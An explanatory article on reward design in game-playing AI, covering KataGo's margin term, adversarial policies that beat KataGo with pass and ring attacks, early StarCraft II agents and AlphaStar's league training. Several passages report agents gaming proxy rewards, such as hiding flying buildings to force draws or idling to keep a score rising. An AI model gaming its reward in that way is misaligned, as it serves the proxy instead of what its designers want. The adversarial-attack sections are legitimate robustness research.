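Here α is the player's estimated lead on the board, k is the komi, counted as negative for Black, and β is larger when the result is more settled. If α + k is 20 and β is 0.3, the chance of winning is 0.9975, and a careless move that loses one point lowers it only to 0.9967. With an imaginary penalty of 20 points, these chances become 0.50 and 0.43, a difference a search can easily detect. When SAI is ahead, it can average its chances over a range of such penalties, so a move that loses points gets a lower value. Morandin and colleagues first demonstrated this on a 7-by-7 board, and a follow-up, *SAI* (2019), extended it to 9 by 9.

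### KataGo adds the margin to the reward

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did. Unlike AlphaZero, it also seeks a larger margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the quantity that its search tries to maximise as

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where x is the final margin and b is the width of the board. The first term is the usual +1 or −1. The second grows with the margin but levels off, so it always lies between −c and c. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The program sets x₀ to the margin that it expects at the start of each search, because the curve is steepest there and small gains count the most.

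With c at 0.4, every win is worth between 0.6 and 1.4, and every loss is worth less than −0.6. The 60-point gamble is therefore worth at most 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, so KataGo would choose the certain win.

But KataGo would choose differently from AlphaGo in the example that opened this section. If its expected margin is a 10-point win and any loss would be by half a point, it values the half-point move at about 0.86 and the 20-point move at about 1.01, so it picks the 20-point move despite the higher risk of losing. Near the expected margin, one extra point adds about as much value as a 0.7 percentage point increase in the chance of winning.

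Wu added the margin term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. Someone reviewing a game wants to know that a move lost five points, even if the winner was never in doubt. The term also gives KataGo something to learn from positions where the winner is already clear. Partly for this reason, KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, though with shorter searches once one side is almost certain to lose. Wu's experiments did not isolate the effect of the margin term on playing strength.

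Wu did measure the effect of another use of the score, which was to train KataGo's network to predict the final margin and who will own each point of the board. These predictions help with credit assignment, though they are not rewards. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership predictions have large errors in that corner. Wu found that without these predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

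### Learning from an ordering of outcomes

Wu had to decide how many points were worth a given risk of losing. Schmidt and colleagues proposed a method that needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. After each game, the program compares the result with those of recent self-play games from the same side. If the result is better than a fraction f of them, the reward is 2f − 1.

Suppose Black lost 60 of the last 100 games and won 40. A half-point win beats only the 60 losses, so f, the share of those games it beats, is 0.6 and the reward is 0.2. A 20-point win that also beats 30 of the earlier wins has an f of 0.9 and a reward of 0.8. As the program improves, large wins become rarer or more common, which changes the reward for a given result. The network therefore predicts the outcome of the game, and the program looks up the current reward for it.

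The ranking has a weakness at the border between winning and losing. In the same example, a half-point loss that is better than 59 of the other losses earns 0.18, almost as much as a half-point win. Schmidt and colleagues therefore also tested a version with a bonus for winning. But someone has to choose the size of the bonus, which brings back part of the problem the ranking was meant to remove.

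Schmidt and colleagues tested these rewards on a small game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and quicker wins rank higher. A program rewarded only for the result had trouble learning to win quickly, and even at the end of training it did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions. A hand-written reward for speed quickly led to perfect play, but it was the same formula the researchers used to grade the programs. The ranking method started more slowly, then learned to play optimally in about the same time as AlphaZero's method. They suggested Go as a natural use for the ranking method but did not test it there.

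### A weak player that beats KataGo

All these changes deal with a reward that leaves out something people want. A program can also play badly with the right reward if training has not taught it how to earn that reward in some positions. Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo may be an example. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the win to his 78th move, which was so unlike earlier game situations that AlphaGo misjudged its importance and followed it with a series of poor moves.

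Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched systematically for such positions in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During both training and play, it could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights.

Its training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. During search, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved to stronger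 versions, and later let KataGo search longer.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large areas that KataGo controlled. A human would regard those stones as dead and KataGo as the clear winner. The game ended when KataGo passed and the adversary then passed too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, areas that still contained the adversary's stray stones did not count for KataGo, so the adversary won with its corner.

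Wang and colleagues do not attribute this to a flaw in the reward, although it can look like one. KataGo had trained under varied rule sets, with the current rules included in its input, and had trained on this set at least as often as any other. The researchers had also turned off its settings for more human-like play. When they prevented KataGo from passing until further play could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

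Researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this protection. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was over 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The win doesn't depend on how dead stones are scored, because the captured stones are off the board.

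This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. At ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

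Yet human amateurs beat both adversaries. The ring adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the results form a cycle, as in rock paper scissors. Researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

People can also use the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an internet server, and once won after giving it nine extra stones. Others have since used the attack against several strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both follow AlphaZero in rewarding only the result, so KataGo's margin term is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

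### Why self-play missed the ring

Idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but both players in KataGo's training games used the same network and shared its mistakes. If the network wrongly rated an endangered ring of stones as safe, neither player had a reason to attack it, so the games rarely produced the loss, scored −1, that would have corrected the estimate.

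Wu had varied KataGo's training positions. He gave Black extra moves in 5% of games, began another 5% with highly unusual openings, and sometimes had the program try an alternative move mid-game. These measures produced many positions that strong players would not normally reach, but KataGo still did not learn to defend a ring.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The existing adversary soon won very few games. The reward had not changed, so the earlier failure came at least partly from positions missing from training. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

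### Three defences, and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had already started, which had more than doubled by then. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

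The third defence replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

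For each defence, the researchers then trained new adversaries against the finished program.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, with more positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
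| Same | ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone gift was a new attack in which KataGo let the adversary capture two stones and then needed to recapture one, but the ban on repeating a position made the recapture illegal. The adversary could then bring a dead group back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its input marks the moves this ban forbids.

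The defences made attacks require more computing, and longer searches helped against some of them. The separately trained adversary won most games when the program it attacked used 512 simulations, but almost none when that program used 4,096. Even so, training the adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it attacked.

The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. Adding the missing positions to training has not been enough either. A network that had learned to handle one kind of ring still lost to another, even though the various rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against.

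Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds weaknesses in game-playing agents with less computing and without training an adversary. Wang and colleagues suggest another approach, training against a varied population of opponents, which needs more computing than ordinary self-play. DeepMind had already done this for StarCraft II with AlphaStar.

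## The first StarCraft II agents and their two rewards, 2017

Two years before AlphaStar reached professional strength, DeepMind's first learning programs for StarCraft II could not win a single game against the easiest built-in opponent. DeepMind and Blizzard had announced their joint project in November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *Google and Blizzard Will Help Researchers Use Starcraft to Train Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, 2016) quotes DeepMind as saying it chose the game because it offered "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real world". In August 2017 the two companies released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), a set of tools that lets a program play the game, along with recordings of 65,000 games between people.

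### What made the game harder than Go

A Go program sees the whole board, while a StarCraft II player has to send out scouts and remember what they found.

Go offers about 250 moves at a time, while StarCraft II has about 300 kinds of action, many of which also need a point on the screen. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, put the number of possible actions at roughly 100 million, even on a small screen of 84 by 84 points. Selecting a group of units accounts for nearly all of them. The player drags a rectangle between two corners, each at any of 7,056 points, and chooses whether to add the new units to those already selected. That makes 7,056 × 7,056 × 2, or about 99.6 million possibilities.

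Games are also much longer. At the faster of two common speeds, StarCraft II updates 22.4 times per second, and DeepMind's agents acted on every eighth update. A half-hour game therefore takes about 5,000 actions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. A player who builds the wrong kind of soldier in the third minute may not discover the mistake until the armies meet much later.

### The outcome and the Blizzard score

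SC2LE lets researchers choose between two rewards. One is the outcome of the game, scored +1, 0 or −1 at the end, as in AlphaZero. In their paper *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues call this "the real reward that we care about". The other is the Blizzard score, which people see only after a match. SC2LE reports it at every step, so a programmer can use each change in the score as a reward. The score adds up a player's unspent resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings, including unfinished ones.

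When a player's workers mine 50 minerals, the score rises by 50. If the player spends them on a marine, the basic soldier of the Terrans (the game's human faction), the stock of minerals falls by 50 but the army is worth 50 more, so the score stays the same. If the marine dies, the score falls by 50. The score does not include enemy losses, so a marine earns no points by winning a fight.

The Blizzard score is a *proxy* for winning, a measurable quantity used as the reward in place of what the designer wants. It changes far more often than the outcome, and players with high scores tend to win. But the score is not zero-sum, because two players who mine without attacking each other can both raise their scores until the minerals run out.

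### No agent learned to win

Vinyals and colleagues tested both rewards with three network designs. The simplest, which they adapted from work on Atari games, condensed the picture of the game into a short list of numbers before choosing an action. The second preserved the layout of the map throughout, which should make it easier to choose where to click. The third added a memory to the second. They tried each design with 100 random choices of settings such as the learning rate. Every run lasted 600 million actions, or nearly seven years of play at the faster speed.

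The agents played Terran against Terran on one tournament map. Their opponent was the easiest of the ten difficulty levels of the game's built-in player, which follows hand-written rules. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a draw. No agent learned to win with either reward.

The training method shows why the outcome gave the agents so little to learn from. It was a form of policy gradient that, like the second pass of AlphaGo's self-play training, multiplied each change to the policy by G − v, where G is the return as the method calculates it and v is the network's estimate of that return. To save time, the method processed at most 40 actions at once, about 14 seconds of play. For any action before the last 40 in a game, G contained only the network's estimate of what would follow, not the game's result.

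Without discounting, if an agent loses every game, v settles near −1. G is also about −1, so the difference between them is close to zero and the weights hardly change, whatever the agent did. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so every game had a winner. SC2LE did not yet support self-play, which might not have helped complete beginners anyway. Two players acting at random would hardly ever destroy all of each other's buildings, so nearly all their games would probably end in draws at the time limit.

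The best agent trained on the outcome used the map-preserving network without memory, and it learned to draw games. Terran buildings can fly, and a player who still has a building has not lost. The agent moved its buildings out of attack range, where the built-in player had trouble destroying them within 30 minutes. Because a draw is worth 0, an agent that expects −1 gets a difference of +1, and the actions that led to the draw become more likely. The reward worked as written, since a draw is better than a loss. But once an agent draws every game, v rises to 0 and the difference disappears again, so the agent can improve further only if it wins a game by chance.

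Agents that trained on the Blizzard score received rewards much more often but did no better. Most of them kept their first workers mining and built nothing. The workers are already mining when a game begins, so the score rises even if the player does nothing. An untrained agent gives random orders that interrupt the workers, so it can raise its reward by leaving them alone. Buying a marine doesn't raise the score, and sending it to fight could lose the agent 50 points.

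Besides failing to win, the agents failed to maximise the proxy score. Extra workers would have raised it further, since they would soon have mined more minerals than the agents spent on them. But a new worker brings no reward when the agent builds it, and the minerals it mines later are mixed with those from all the other workers, so the agent has trouble connecting the gain with the decision to build.

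A later program had more success with the outcome as its reward. It was hierarchical, with higher-level decisions directing lower-level ones. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that rewarding only wins and losses gave good results against weak built-in opponents, but relatively poor ones at difficulty level 7. The good results suggest that the outcome was a usable reward for an agent that could sometimes win. When trained on the Blizzard score, the program sometimes kept improving its score against a level-2 opponent when it should have attacked, and missed its best chance to win.

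### Seven smaller games

SC2LE also included seven mini-games, each with its own map, time limit and reward. Vinyals and colleagues compared their agents with a novice, who was one of DeepMind's game testers, and a player from Grandmaster, the game's top league. The table gives average scores. The trained agents' scores are somewhat flattering because each comes from the best network design and the best of its 100 settings.

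| Mini-game | What earns reward | Random actions | Best trained agent | Game tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | reaching a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | picking up minerals from the ground | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | finding and killing scattered enemies | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| DefeatRoaches | +10 per enemy killed, −1 per marine lost | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
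| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | +5 per enemy killed, −1 per marine lost | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | resources collected | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | marines built | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents matched or beat the tester in three games where a few good actions soon earn a reward. They did worst in BuildMarines, which Vinyals and colleagues say is perhaps the closest to the full game. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) explain the difficulty in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*. The agent has to gather minerals, build a supply depot and a barracks, and then train a marine, and it receives no reward until the first marine is finished. An agent that starts with random actions rarely completes the sequence.

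Agents trained on this reward did worse than the best of many networks with random weights. The researchers tried each random network for 20 games and kept the best, which averaged 8 marines, compared with 6 for the best trained agent.

The results on CollectMineralsAndGas support the explanation for the idle agents in the full game. An agent acting at random collected only 12 units of resources on average, presumably because it kept taking workers away from the minerals. An agent could improve greatly by leaving the workers alone, and only the best of the map-preserving agents also learned to produce more workers.

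### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Reward shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point.

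Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final step to the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between positions, each of those steps gives 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back then brings a total reward of 1, and a program can repeat these two steps forever.

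In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem better. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and no discount, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back now loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

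Over a whole game of T steps, the potential of each state along the way enters the total once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, discounts included:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence this term, because it depends only on where the game started. It shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

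Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the final potential must also be zero when a step limit ends a game early. Otherwise an agent could gain by reaching the limit in a state with a high potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that unless the designer knows more about the environment, only a potential-based bonus for moving between states is sure to preserve the best policy.

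The Blizzard score could serve as a potential for reward shaping. Suppose the potential is the score divided by 10,000, rewards are not discounted, and a game starts with a score of 1,000. One policy wins with a final score of 5,000, and another draws with 9,000. If the designer adds the changes in potential to the outcome and sets the final potential to zero, the win is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the draw 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the agent receives only the changes in score, the win is worth 4,000 and the draw 8,000, so the agent should prefer the draw.

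DeepMind gave its score-trained agents the Blizzard score instead of the game's outcome, although Vinyals and colleagues call the score a "shaping reward". Bahrpeyma restricts the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy to rewards added to the original one. A reward that replaces the original needs a separate proof that it leads to the same best policy, and there is none for the Blizzard score.

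In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) kept the original reward in a simulated game of capture the flag between two boats. Players score points for events such as taking the flag or tagging the opponent, and lose points for leaving the field. The researchers added potential terms to these points, including some to help a boat learn where the boundaries were. They report that the boats learned faster and scored higher with the added terms than without them.

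Ng, Harada and Russell's result concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. The best action then earns zero and every worse action earns less, so the agent can judge each action immediately. But when Müller and Kudenko gave a program these potentials while it learned to cross a 25-by-25 grid, how quickly it learned depended on its initial estimates of the return. It learned quickly when they were 0.01, but had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

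Nobody knows the true value of a position in StarCraft II, but a network can estimate it from games between people. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 recorded games to predict the winner from what one player could see at a single moment. Their best network was right 64% of the time overall. During the first two minutes it did no better than chance, and by the fifteenth minute it was still right only 65% of the time. Used as a potential, the network would have given an agent almost no guidance on its opening moves.

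The same networks also learned to predict the player's next action, which proved more useful. When such a network played the full game, it built larger armies than the reward-trained agents had built in the BuildMarines mini-game, even though those agents had far fewer actions to choose from. Vinyals and colleagues proposed starting with a network that imitates people and then training it on the game outcome, as DeepMind later did with AlphaStar.

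## AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster with the game outcome and human games, 2018 to 2026

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players and then trained to win, as DeepMind had proposed in 2017. By October 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active players on Blizzard's European server. Its win-loss reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it arrived once per game, after thousands of actions. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices for each action, partly because it could give an order to any combination of its units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain how they made such a rare reward usable, in large part by using human games.

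### Imitating 971,000 games

The recorded games came from players in the top 22% by MMR, Blizzard's rating system. AlphaStar's network learned to predict a player's next action from an overview map, a list of visible units, and a memory of what had happened earlier in the game. It chose each action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act again. Each choice could depend on the ones before it, so the network never had to compare all 10²⁶ combinations at once.

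DeepMind also summarised each player's strategy in a record called z, which listed the player's first 20 units and buildings, and every unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it could learn how someone with a particular plan acts at each moment. The researchers left z blank 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without a plan.

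DeepMind trained one network for each of StarCraft II's three factions, the Terrans, the Zerg and the Protoss, then trained them further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In matches of Protoss against Protoss, this raised the win rate from 87% to 96% against the built-in player's "elite" level, the strongest that doesn't cheat. On Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, the imitation networks averaged a rating of 3,699, better than 84% of human players. They reached that rating without any reward, while DeepMind's reward-trained agents of 2017 had never beaten the easiest built-in level.

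### The outcome reward and the pseudo-rewards

Reinforcement learning started from the weights of these networks, with the undiscounted game outcome as the reward. Because the agents could already play, they won some games and lost others, so the outcome carried some information about their actions.

The game outcome was still a poor guide to new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, it loses more often, so it learns to stop building them. It would discover that aircraft can win only if it built them and used them well over thousands of steps, which almost never happens by chance.

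DeepMind therefore gave some of its agents extra rewards, called *pseudo-rewards*, for following a plan from a human game. The researchers drew a z at random from the human data, gave it to the agent as input, and compared what the agent built with what the human had built.

For the opening, AlphaStar's pseudo-reward used the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into another. If the human built a pylon, a gateway, a gas plant and a cybernetics core, and the agent skipped only the gas plant, the distance is 1. For the rest of the game, the pseudo-reward used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries on which two lists of equal length differ. Suppose each entry records whether a player built a given type of unit. If the human built stalkers, immortals and observers, and the agent built stalkers and void rays, the distance is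 3, because they differ on immortals, observers and void rays. In both cases, a smaller distance means a higher pseudo-reward.

Each type of pseudo-reward applied only 25% of the time. The network had a separate value function for each, so it estimated its chance of winning separately from how closely it was following the plan.

Pseudo-rewards can conflict with the game's outcome. An agent may copy a human opening faithfully and lose, or abandon it in response to the opponent and win. Potential-based shaping has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but Vinyals and colleagues offer no such proof for these rewards. When AlphaStar played people online, it received no plan to follow.

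### A penalty for leaving human play

DeepMind also penalised every agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. It measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty is part of the loss, not the reward, but like a dense reward it applies throughout the game, whoever wins. If people often send out a scout in the third minute, an agent that stops scouting incurs the penalty at once, long before it loses a game for lack of the information a scout would have found.

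### Learning from games that older copies played

Twelve agents trained at the same time, each on 16,000 simultaneous matches. The copies that played these matches were always slightly out of date, because the network went on learning in the meantime. Learning from the games of an older policy is called *off-policy* learning, and it needs a correction. AlphaStar multiplied each change to the policy by

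$$\rho = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid s,z)}\right)$$

where π with θ is the current policy and π with θ′ the older one. If the older copy chose an action with probability 20% and the current network gives it 10%, the change counts half. If the current network gives it 40%, the ratio would be 2, but the formula caps it at 1. A method called V-trace applies such corrections over a sequence of actions. For the value function, DeepMind used temporal-difference learning, as in TD-Gammon, and left out the correction.

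It added a new rule, the *upgoing policy update*, to help with credit assignment. The rule replaces the ordinary return with

$$G^{U}_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G^{U}_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1},z)\ \ge\ V(s_{t+1},z)\\[2pt] r_t + V(s_{t+1},z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where V is the estimated value of a state and Q the estimated value of taking a given action there. As long as each later action is at least as good as expected, the rule keeps following the actual game. At the first action that is worse than expected, it stops and uses the estimate from just before.

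Suppose an agent's position has a value of 0. A good action raises it to 0.3, a second good action raises it to 0.4, and a blunder then drops it to −0.6. The agent goes on to lose. The ordinary return is −1 for all three actions, so all three become less likely. Under the upgoing rule, the first action's return is 0.4, the value just before the blunder. This is higher than the starting value of 0, so the first action becomes more likely even though the agent lost.

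DeepMind tested these methods by training an agent against a fixed set of opponents. The agent won 49% of its games with V-trace alone, 73% with temporal-difference learning, and 82% with the upgoing update. During training, the value function also received the opponent's observations, and without them the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. A value function that receives only one side's observations may rate a position as good until a hidden army arrives, and its estimate may then drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the agent's latest action.

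### How self-play goes in circles

In StarCraft II the outcome also depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose there are only three strategies. An early attack beats a player who invests in a second base, a heavily defended base beats the early attack, and the player with two bases outgrows the player who defends heavily. Each strategy wins 80% of its games against the one it beats.

An agent that trains only against itself starts with early attacks. It finds that defending wins 80% of the time and switches to defence. It then learns that a second base beats defence, and later returns to early attacks. Each switch raises its average reward from 0 against an equal opponent to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the agent ends up with its original strategy.

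If the agent instead plays equally often against all three earlier versions, each strategy wins (80 + 50 + 20)/3 = 50% of its games, so the agent gains nothing by cycling through them again. Playing against a mixture of all past versions is called *fictitious self-play*. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post from October of that year, reports that fictitious self-play was still too weak for StarCraft II. One problem is that an agent wastes many games on old versions that it already beats almost every time. DeepMind built a *league* instead, in which agents train against a growing collection of frozen copies and choose some opponents more often than others. An agent A meets a past player B with probability

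$$\frac{f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The usual choice for f is (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat. Take an agent that beats three past players in 95%, 60% and 20% of games, and let p be 2. The three weights are 0.0025, 0.16 and 0.64, so the agent plays the easiest opponent in 0.3% of its games, the middle one in 20% and the hardest in 80%.

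An agent that plays only against much stronger opponents learns little. For such cases DeepMind used f(x) = x(1 − x), which gives the same three opponents 11%, 54% and 36% of the games. The variance of an outcome of +1 or −1 is 4x(1 − x), so this rule picks opponents in proportion to how uncertain the result is.

The league had three kinds of agent:

- Three *main agents*, one per race, were the ones that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15% went to past main agents that they had forgotten how to beat and to past main exploiters.
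- Three *main exploiters* played only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
- Six *league exploiters* played against all past players and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After each frozen copy, DeepMind reset them with a probability of 25%.

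Exploiters receive the same +1 and −1 as main agents, but they have to beat different opponents. An exploiter can therefore earn a high reward with a surprise attack that would fail against most other players. The main agent then loses to that attack until it learns a defence.

Training lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's tensor processors for each agent, and added almost 900 players to the league. DeepMind counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among these players that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, every player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles contained only main agents, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

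### The matches of December 2018

An earlier version of AlphaStar had already beaten professionals. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes two five-game series played in December 2018 against Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), who was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. AlphaStar won all ten games. All of them were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and Wünsch normally plays Zerg.

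That version also had a league, but its agents' goals varied more. Some had to beat one particular competitor, and some got an extra incentive to build more of a certain unit.

Critics doubted that the matches were fair. AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map, as if playing with a zoomed-out view, while a person has to move the camera from place to place. Critics also objected to its speed. DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. Five days later it clarified in the post that Wünsch's figure was high because of the way he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either man. A few seconds of very fast, precise control can decide a battle, and an average doesn't capture such bursts.

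DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera. This version was almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal ratings, and DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won the matches through better decisions rather than faster clicking or a wider view. But Komincz beat a prototype with a camera that had trained for seven days.

For the final version, DeepMind agreed on limits with professional players and Blizzard employees. AlphaStar had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. The delay could be longer because AlphaStar decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. As Terran it averaged 183 effective actions per minute to its human opponents' 174, but its peak was 571 and theirs was 873. Wünsch, by then a co-author of the paper, wrote that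 AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

The limit on AlphaStar's actions probably did not make it weaker. In DeepMind's tests, an agent with no limit did worse than one with the normal limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the unlimited agent's training focused more on fine control of its units and less on varied strategies. The tests compared programs with each other, so they do not show how much speed helps against people.

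### Ratings on Battle.net

The final agents played 30 games per race under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Blizzard's system picked the opponents.

| Race | Games won | Rating (MMR) | Share of players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

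All three ratings fall within Grandmaster, Blizzard's highest league. The 99.8% figure holds for even the lowest of the three, and the average is better. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* accordingly places AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players. But Grandmaster is some way below world champion. To check its calculations, DeepMind worked out Wünsch's rating from his last 200 matches and got 6,334, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best.

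Anonymity also protected AlphaStar, because opponents who did not know they were playing it could not study its earlier games or try the same trick repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. In Go, a search for weaknesses through repeated play uncovered the ring attack on KataGo. Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version of AlphaStar.

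### What human games and the league contributed

To measure how much each part contributed, DeepMind ran a smaller experiment with one map, only Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. On the rating scale below, a player that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" player 418, and the built-in "elite" player 603. From the fourth row onwards, each row adds one part to the row above.

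| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| + penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| + plans from human games (z) | 1,540 |
| + main exploiters | 1,693 |
| + league exploiters | 1,824 |

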